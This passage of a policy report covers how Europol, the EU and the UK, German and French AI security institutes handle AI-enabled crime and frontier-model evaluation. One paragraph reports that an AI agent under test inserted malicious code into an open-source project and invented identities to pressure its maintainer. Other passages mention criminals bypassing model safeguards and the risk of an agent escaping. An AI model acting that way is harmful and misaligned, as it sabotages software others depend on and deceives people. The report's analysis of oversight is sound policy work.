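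The Danish police identified 273 subscribers to the platform in 19 countries and alerted the authorities there, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Operation Cumberland* (2025). The Syracuse Journal of International Law and Commerce's *Operation Cumberland* (2025) describes how Europol's cybercrime centre and the joint taskforce helped coordinate the police forces and analysed data for them. For example, information from Europol led the cybercrime unit in Banja Luka, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, to a man suspected of using the platform, where subscribers paid through PayPal, according to the Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others*.

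Police in several countries made arrests on 26 February 2025. By then, they had arrested 25 people, searched 33 homes and seized 173 devices. Each force decided for itself what to do with the Danish information. The Australian police opened their own investigation and searched two homes under warrants. They charged two men under Australian law, which punishes possession of child abuse material with up to 15 years in prison, whether or not the child is real.

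Some countries had no law against AI-generated child abuse material. The BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* quotes Europol as saying that this made the case "exceptionally challenging" for investigators. Europol cannot legislate, but the EU can set minimum rules for such offences, and the Commission had proposed in 2024 to make AI-generated abuse material a crime in all member states.

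None of these accounts mentions a model developer, either as a suspect or as a source of evidence. Europol writes that offenders often get around content moderation by making such images offline, using models they have trained on real abuse material. If the Danish suspect did the same, no developer had records of his work, and the AI Office could have done little about it. Such image generators also don't have to be frontier models. The case is therefore good evidence of how European police cooperate against AI-enabled crime, but it shows very little about how they would deal with a model like Mythos.

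### What the threat assessments say about AI

Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) covers organised crime as a whole, and *Europol warns of AI-driven crime threats* summarises its findings on AI. Gangs use AI to write messages in many languages and to impersonate people convincingly, which makes fraud cheaper and easier to expand.

In its cybercrime assessment of April 2026, Europol considers fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime. Fraudsters use AI to write call-centre scripts and use voice bots to screen potential victims before a human takes over. Ransomware groups use AI to help assemble their programs, which is one reason new groups appear so easily. On the dark web, criminals can buy language models without safeguards, but they also often use public models whose safeguards they have bypassed. When they use public models, the developer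 has a chance to notice the misuse and block the account.

Hardly any of the assessment's many figures are about AI. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. Reports of financial sexual extortion to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose from 13,842 in the first half of 2024 to 23,593 in the first half of 2025. Neither figure measures how many offenders used AI, or how many crimes would have failed without it.

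Europol is also not quite consistent about AI agents. It calls their use by criminals a developing trend in its assessment's chapter on fraud, but writes in the outlook that criminals have already begun to use agents that can carry out "entire criminal workflows" with little or no human involvement. It describes no such case. The assessment relies mainly on investigations that Europol supported in 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it probably understates what criminals can do now.

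### Terrorism as a crime and as a threat to the state

Terrorism is part of Europol's mandate, and the agency has had a counter-terrorism centre since 2016. The Court of Justice also gives terrorism as an example of a threat to national security. The same plot can therefore be a matter for both Europol and an intelligence service that has no obligations to Europol.

Suppose a domestic intelligence service learns that a man has been asking a chatbot how to make explosives. As long as the service only watches him, it can keep the case to itself. If the police open a criminal investigation, they would normally send his details to Europol, whose analysts might find his telephone number in a French or Dutch case. National law and practice determine when the police open an investigation. Germany keeps its intelligence services separate from the police, whereas Denmark's domestic intelligence service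 is part of the police. Europol may therefore learn of two similar plots at different times, or never learn of one of them.

The chatbot's developer may be the first to know about the man. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life must inform the police of the member state concerned. If it cannot tell which state that is, it can inform Europol. It is unclear how far this duty applies to chatbots, because legislators wrote it for services that store and share what users post.

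Attacks on behalf of a foreign state raise a similar problem. In April 2025, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen noted that Europol's mandate did not include sabotage or hybrid threats (hostile acts short of war, such as cyberattacks and disinformation), according to *EU Commission to propose expanding the role of pan-European police agency Europol* (2025). Europol can still help if the individual acts are crimes. In July 2025 it coordinated an operation against NoName057(16), a pro-Russian network that overloaded the websites of governments and companies. Police from 19 countries, supported by ENISA, disrupted more than 100 servers. But the core group was in Russia, beyond the reach of European police, and the network soon resumed its attacks.

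### Why intelligence services cooperate elsewhere

The heads of Europe's domestic intelligence services have met since around 1970 in the Club de Berne, an informal group outside the EU. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, its members created the Counter Terrorism Group, which also includes Norway and Switzerland. Since 2016, officers from these services have worked together on a shared platform in the Netherlands. Europol, also based in the Netherlands, does not run the platform and has no right to see its data.

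The treaties allow this separation, but the intelligence services also have practical reasons for it. A service may normally pass on a partner's information only with the partner's consent. If it broke this rule, the partner might stop sharing, which would be especially damaging if the partner were American. Information that reaches Europol may go on to police forces in many countries and end up in a court file. A defence lawyer can then ask where it came from, and the answer could expose an informant.

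Europol therefore sees mainly what police forces and companies send it. It may not know that an intelligence service has identified the foreign state behind a group of hackers, or that an uncharged extremist is trying to get an AI model to help make a pathogen. National governments can see more because they control both their police and their intelligence services, but each sees mainly its own part of the threat. If Europol's files contain few AI cases, that is weak evidence that terrorists are not using AI.

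The separation also makes oversight harder. In 2018 the review bodies of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland warned that each could examine only its own country's service, while the services were exchanging more and more data. No EU authority fills this gap. Europol, by contrast, answers to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and to a joint committee of the European Parliament and national parliaments.

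### Europol's own use of AI

Europol is a police agency, so it has to comply with the AI Act. It is a deployer when it uses an AI system, and also a provider when it develops one and puts it into service under its own name. The Act's prohibitions have applied to it since February 2025. For example, it may not build a face recognition database by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. The EDPS supervises Europol under the Act and can fine it up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice.

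Several typical police uses of AI count as high-risk, such as assessing the reliability of evidence or profiling suspects during an investigation. Europol will need human oversight, records of how the system operates, and an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights for these uses. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for such systems to December 2027. A program that only translates seized chat messages would probably not be high-risk.

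A longer transition applies to AI components of the EU's large databases on borders, migration and security, including the Schengen Information System, which lists wanted and missing people, and Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. Components in service before the Act's cut-off date do not have to comply until the end of 2030. Europol can search several of these databases, but another agency, eu-LISA, runs them. Europol's own databases are not covered by this transition. Europol still has almost as long as eu-LISA, because high-risk systems that public authorities already use when the rules take effect generally have until August 2030 to comply.

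### The proposed new mandate

On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed a new Europol regulation to replace the 2016 one. *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to double Europol's staff and has set aside about €3 billion for the agency in the next EU budget. The European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation* (2026) puts the additional cost to the EU at €1.053 billion. Member states would have to spend about €590 million over seven years, mainly to connect their own systems to Europol's.

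Under the proposal, investigators from different countries could work on the same files in a shared data space and use tools that Europol develops. Europol would open support offices in the member states, staffed by police officers who have worked at the agency before. In a case like Operation Cumberland, the Danish police could then share their evidence with other forces faster. The Commission wants a "truly operational police agency", but a regulation cannot override Article 88, so Europol would still be unable to arrest anyone.

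The more important change concerns personal data. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) explains that Europol may currently store data only on limited categories of people, such as suspects and victims, and only when there are signs that the data are relevant. Statewatch argues that the proposal would let Europol go "fishing" in data about people with no link to an investigation and decide afterwards what it needs. Europol would also become the central contact for companies that share information with the police, and could apply for EU research money to develop policing technology.

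The proposal responds to a real need. When police shut down Cryptomixer, a money-laundering service, in November 2025, they seized more than 12 terabytes of data, and nobody can tell in advance which names in such a collection matter. But Europol's record justifies some distrust. In January 2022 the EDPS ordered it to delete data on people without an established link to crime, and a few months later the EU changed the law to let Europol keep much of it. In May 2026 former officials told journalists that the agency had for years run "shadow systems" outside its main network and its data protection rules. Front-LEX, a legal organisation, has asked the EDPS to ban these systems. It would be sensible to settle that complaint before giving Europol far more data and AI tools to search it.

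According to Stanciuc, the Commission promises stronger oversight but expects no additional governance costs because it also wants to simplify procedures. The European Judicial Network's *Revision of the Eurojust Regulation and EIO Directive proposed* (2026) notes that Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal. The governments are not known to have agreed on a common position, but they need only a qualified majority to approve the reform. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes major overhaul of Europol* gives 1 January 2028 as the planned start of the new mandate.

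## Germany's and France's AI security institutes

An AI security institute tries to find out what a model can do before anyone misuses it, whereas Europol learns about criminal uses of AI mostly from crimes that have already happened. Britain has had such an institute since 2023, France since 2025 and Germany since August 2026. These institutes usually have no power to regulate developers, but because they belong to national governments, they can work on national security, unlike the Commission.

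### The British pattern

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British ministry for science and technology. It has more than 250 staff, according to *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper by Bitkom, a large German digital industry association. Within eleven weeks of its founding, the institute had recruited experts from leading AI companies, and the prime minister at the time personally helped to recruit the first of them. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) puts the institute's budget at £66 million a year and adds that it has priority access to computing power and can pay better than the rest of the civil service.

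Developers show the institute unreleased models voluntarily, which Bitkom says they do because they benefit from its expertise. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* notes that the institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release of Mythos. But developers can stop sharing models at any time, and the institute reportedly did not have Mythos 5.1 in September.

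The institute's own tests have also gone wrong. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes how an AI agent under evaluation in July 2026 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The testers had deliberately given the agent internet access and were not actively monitoring it. The institute discovered the incident itself, made it public and set out to change its testing practices. Any country that copies the institute takes on the same risk, because evaluators often have to remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do.

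### Germany's virtual institute

Germany promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to support the development of AI security institutes. The National Security Council, a cabinet committee that Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to set up a German one, two months after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. At first the German government had no access to Mythos, although its cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was in contact with Anthropic, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger wanted the new institute to test such models quickly and advise the government.

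The German government announced the institute's start on 31 August under the name AISI Deutschland. For now it is a "virtual" institution in Berlin that draws on two existing authorities. The BSI handles security, above all whether a model can help attackers break into computer systems. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, handles safety, meaning the danger that a model causes harm in other ways, for instance because people lose control of it. The digital and interior ministries share responsibility for the institute. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) reports that the institute is meant to be a "think and do tank" rather than a regulator, and that it already exchanges information with France, Britain and the AI Office.

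If the institute found that a new model could break into hospital networks, it could warn the ministries in Berlin. The government also wants it to share security-relevant findings with companies and civil society, so the hospitals might learn of the danger too. But the institute could not order the developer to act.

### What Germany has yet to decide

The National Security Council's decision refers mainly to cybersecurity. The digital ministry has said the institute will cover more subjects in a second phase, but has not named all of them. Bitkom wants the institute to study cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation, which are roughly the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence would add privacy, ethics and the use of AI in workplaces and hospitals, according to Wählisch. Bitkom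 replies that other authorities already deal with such questions. A new institute with few staff would probably do better to start with Bitkom's list, because hardly anyone else in Germany can test frontier models.

Pralle and colleagues also ask which models the institute should examine. A specialised model trained on genetic data might help someone design a pathogen even if it is not a general-purpose model under the AI Act. The AI Office could do little about such a model, so a national institute that examined only chatbots and similar models would leave a gap in oversight.

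Pay is a more immediate problem. A German rule forbids bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees, and AI companies pay far more. Bitkom therefore suggests setting up the institute as a limited company (GmbH) wholly owned by the federal government, as do Pralle and colleagues. Kira, a centre for AI risks, makes the same proposal in *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register.

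The suggested example for the institute is SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for disruptive innovation. It is a state-owned company with its own law, which lets it decide when it has compelling reasons to pay salaries above the usual limit. It can also carry 30 per cent of its annual federal funding into later years, which would help an institute whose priorities may change within weeks of a model's release. State-owned companies do not get these freedoms automatically, so parliament would have to pass a similar law for the institute. As the sole owner, the government would still appoint the director and could give instructions.

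Wählisch points out that the Trump administration renamed the American institute in 2025 and shifted its mission towards competitiveness. To protect the German institute's independence, he recommends stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. The government could write both into the law that sets up the company, but it would have to be willing to let the institute publish findings that embarrass it.

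The launch announcement gave no figures for staff or funding, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). Bitkom had asked for at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that. It wants the government to release the money only as the institute recruits outstanding people. This condition is sensible because an institute with mediocre evaluators would have little to offer developers, even with a large budget.

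The institute's permanent location is also undecided. Saarbrücken, Munich, Darmstadt, Dresden and Bonn all had supporters, and the state of Saarland offered to pay the rent for a time. Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin because the institute will have to brief ministries at short notice and may have to discuss classified material with them. By early December there was no public sign that the legal form, budget or second location had been decided, or that the institute had published an evaluation of a frontier model.

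### A regulator inside the institute

The two authorities that make up the German institute are themselves regulators. The Federal Network Agency has a central role in enforcing the AI Act in Germany, and the federal states can also delegate supervision of AI systems to it, according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026). The BSI has enforcement powers in information security.

A developer might therefore hesitate to show the institute an unreleased model, because if the testers found a dangerous capability, the Federal Network Agency could ask the Commission to use its powers against the company. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute give the two regulators only general findings that do not identify a developer. This would be hard to guarantee while the institute consists of people from those regulators, which is a good reason to keep the virtual phase short.

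### France: INESIA and its parent

The French government founded its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence (INESIA) in January 2025 without creating a new legal entity. The Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, steers INESIA together with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise.

INESIA has four members, all of which existed before it was created. ANSSI contributes its knowledge of cybersecurity, and Inria, the national institute for digital research, provides scientists. LNE, the national testing laboratory, tests whether products perform as they should. PEReN is a government team of data specialists that helps regulators examine digital services. If a hospital wanted to use an AI system for diagnosis, ANSSI could look for ways to attack the system while LNE checked how often it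 was wrong.

INESIA's members supply its staff, and it has no separately published budget to compare with the British institute's. In 2025 it took part in joint tests by an international network of such institutes, which checked whether AI agents leaked sensitive information or assisted fraud in different languages. Its published roadmap for 2026 and 2027 includes systemic risks and support for regulators. None of this work is an independent French assessment of a model like Mythos.

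ANSSI is INESIA's closest link to the security services. The SGDSN has overseen ANSSI since the agency was founded in 2009. ANSSI protects networks and responds to attacks, but it is not an intelligence service and does not carry out attacks. Its director, Vincent Strubel, considers this separation one reason for the French system's success, since companies can call ANSSI after an attack without involving an intelligence service. The SGDSN also chairs the C4 coordination group, where ANSSI meets the foreign and domestic intelligence services, the military cyber command, the arms procurement agency and the foreign ministry, as Strubel explains in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 67* (2026). If ANSSI learned from an INESIA test that a model could attack power stations, it could discuss the finding in C4 the same week.

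### What ANSSI's director told parliament

On 30 April 2026, Strubel testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026), he said that ANSSI had no access to Mythos and had to analyse it from indirect accounts. He saw the model as an important step in a development already under way, and thought other developers were reaching a similar level.

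Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, also said that Mythos could find flaws and help exploit them, but that a human still had to carry out the whole attack. The British institute had already seen Mythos complete a simulated attack by itself. The two accounts may be compatible, because a simulated network is easier to attack than a real one with people defending it. But the British institute could judge from its own experiments, while Strubel had to rely on what others wrote.

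His testimony also weakens the argument that having an institute is enough for a country to get access. INESIA had existed for more than a year, and ANSSI was one of its members. Supporters of the British approach can reply that INESIA is a network of busy organisations and lacks the money and star researchers that attract developers to London. Britain's close relationship with the United States may also have helped. The evidence does not show which of these mattered most.

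Strubel warned that dependence on foreign technology could let a foreign government use export controls as a "kill switch" for digital services. He said such risks were not theoretical, and the American order against Anthropic's models confirmed this six weeks later. He thought nobody had a solution for a general loss of American or Chinese technology. Even if existing programs kept running, they would soon become unsafe without updates.

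ANSSI certifies cloud services under a demanding scheme called SecNumCloud. A certified provider may use foreign software, but the provider must be European and run the service itself, so that the foreign supplier can neither read the data nor switch off the service. A frontier model could work in the same way only if its developer allowed a European company to run it. None of the access arrangements for Mythos in Europe is known to allow this.

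### Mythos, military code and Palantir

Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, has warned against letting Anthropic's Mythos model scan military code. Such a scan could reveal the weak points of a weapon or command system to whoever operates the model. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, Anthropic reportedly sends engineers to help the US government use its models, even for offensive operations, which adds to the concern. Mensch also has a commercial interest, since Mistral sells an alternative and he has called for governments to be required to buy European AI.

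In *Getting frontier access*, the policy writer Simon Grimm considers such an obligation dangerous because European models are less capable, and a government that defends its networks with them may face an attacker with a better model. He also doubts that public contracts could close the gap. Even if three large governments together paid Mistral $3 billion a year, that would be about 6 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, by his estimate in June.

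Grimm proposes that American developers install their models on offline computers inside each country. He compares this to Britain's nuclear missiles, which Britain controls but the United States helps to maintain. A ministry could then scan military code without sending it abroad, which would answer most of Mensch's objection. The model would still need updates from the developer, and the US government would have to permit the export. Developers might well be unwilling to put their most valuable models on servers they do not control.

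Governments have an easier choice with data-analysis software because there are European alternatives to Palantir. The French and German domestic intelligence services have already replaced it. The French service switched soon after renewing its Palantir contract. In May 2026, a member of parliament complained that the service had extended the contract only the previous December. When the inquiry asked Strubel about Palantir, he declined to discuss the company's politics but said a democracy should not depend on suppliers that challenge the legislature's rules.

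### The other member states

France is the only EU member on Bitkom's list of countries with an AI security institute, which was compiled before Germany launched its own. Other member states have authorities that deal with parts of the problem. Spain has an agency for supervising AI, and Italy has given its cybersecurity agency supervisory tasks under the AI Act, but both are mainly regulators, not laboratories for frontier models. The Dutch, Irish and Belgian cybersecurity authorities have given advice on frontier models. A country like Slovenia has to rely on ENISA, the AI Office, the developers' own reports and whatever larger partners decide to share. Pralle and colleagues note that even Germany will depend substantially on foreign partners until its institute is complete.

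### What a national institute can do that the EU cannot

Evaluators need secret knowledge for some tests, such as judging whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon. They have to know which of the model's answers are correct and which missing steps it supplies. A national institute can ask its country's weapons experts and intelligence services, while an EU body would first have to persuade governments to share the material. A national institute can also keep the results classified. However, Bitkom expects that the German institute will need a legal basis for access to classified information.

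A national institute can also examine dangers that concern only its own country. The AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's effect on the EU market. If Mythos could break a program that only German town halls use, the damage in Germany might be serious, but the AI Office would have less reason than the BSI to look for that capability.

Governments can make their own arrangements with developers and other institutes. Germany has agreed joint statements on cooperation with France and Britain. The British institute might give German evaluators a test it does not want to publish, such as a set of tasks that would show criminals what to try. Britain might be less willing to give the same test to an EU agency whose board includes all 27 member states.

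### What it costs to do this 27 times

If every member state funded an institute at the level Bitkom proposes for Germany, the total would be about €2 billion a year. Small countries will not fund one at that level, so a few countries will have good evaluators and the others will have none. A hospital in Munich may then hear of a flaw in its software before a hospital in Ljubljana that uses the same software, particularly if the German authorities have classified the finding.

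Developers would receive up to 27 requests for the same model, one from each member state. Each laboratory that holds a version without safeguards is another place where somebody might steal it or an agent might escape, so a cautious developer would have good reason to refuse most requests. It could also choose the countries that ask the easiest questions. Germany and France have enough influence to insist on their terms, but a country as small as Malta does not.

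The two institutes might also reach different conclusions about the same model. If the French institute considered it safe and the German one did not, ENISA would have to decide what to tell the other 25 governments, and it might not be allowed to see the evidence. Wählisch warns that even within Germany, overlapping bodies could produce competing assessments and leave it unclear who must respond.

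### Who should assess frontier models?

Grimm and Bitkom want strong national institutes modelled on Britain's, while the Commission plans to fund a European evaluator. These plans are compatible, and Bitkom wants the German institute to work closely with the AI Office. But evaluators and money are scarce, and developers will not cooperate equally with all of these bodies.

| Body | Form | Known staff and budget | Can it compel a developer? |
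|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a ministry | More than 250 staff, £66 million a year | No |
| INESIA | Network of four French public bodies | No separate figures | No |
| AISI Deutschland | Virtual institute of two federal authorities | No figures | No |
| AI Office's safety unit | Part of the European Commission | More than 40 staff | Yes, under the AI Act |

Only the British institute has moved quickly so far. It published results on Mythos months before ENISA had access to the model. France had an institute but no access, and Germany needed two years to found one. The planned European evaluator should follow in 2027, and a new national institute in another country would be unlikely to be ready before then.

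Both sides have to recruit from the same small group of experts. Grimm praises some of the AI Office's staff but criticises its rigid pay scales, slow hiring and balancing of nationalities. He is right that these rules make it hard to compete with Anthropic or OpenAI. Germany's ordinary public-sector rules are no better, which is why the proposed company matters so much. The Commission might avoid its own rules by paying an outside organisation to run the European evaluator. If several governments bid for the same experts, they will mostly drive up each other's costs.

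Developers will probably trust an institute more if it cannot fine them. They may show it a model months before release, when there is still time to change it, and explain what worries their own engineers. Like the German institute, the European evaluator would support a regulator, so both could have difficulty gaining this trust. But Wählisch points out that an institute may lose access to a company's next model if it criticises the company too sharply. A company can also advertise that a government tested its model without saying what the government found.

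Only the Commission has legal power over the developers. If AISI Deutschland found that a model could shut down hospitals and the company refused to add safeguards, the institute could warn the German government but could not stop the sale. The Federal Network Agency could ask the Commission to act, but under the strict separation that Pralle and colleagues suggest, it might never receive the evidence.

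Germany could reduce this problem by telling developers in advance which findings the institute will always report to the AI Office, such as a model's ability to attack critical infrastructure by itself. Some companies might then share less with the institute. It would get access to more models if it promised them complete discretion, but then it could not report even the most serious findings to the AI Office.
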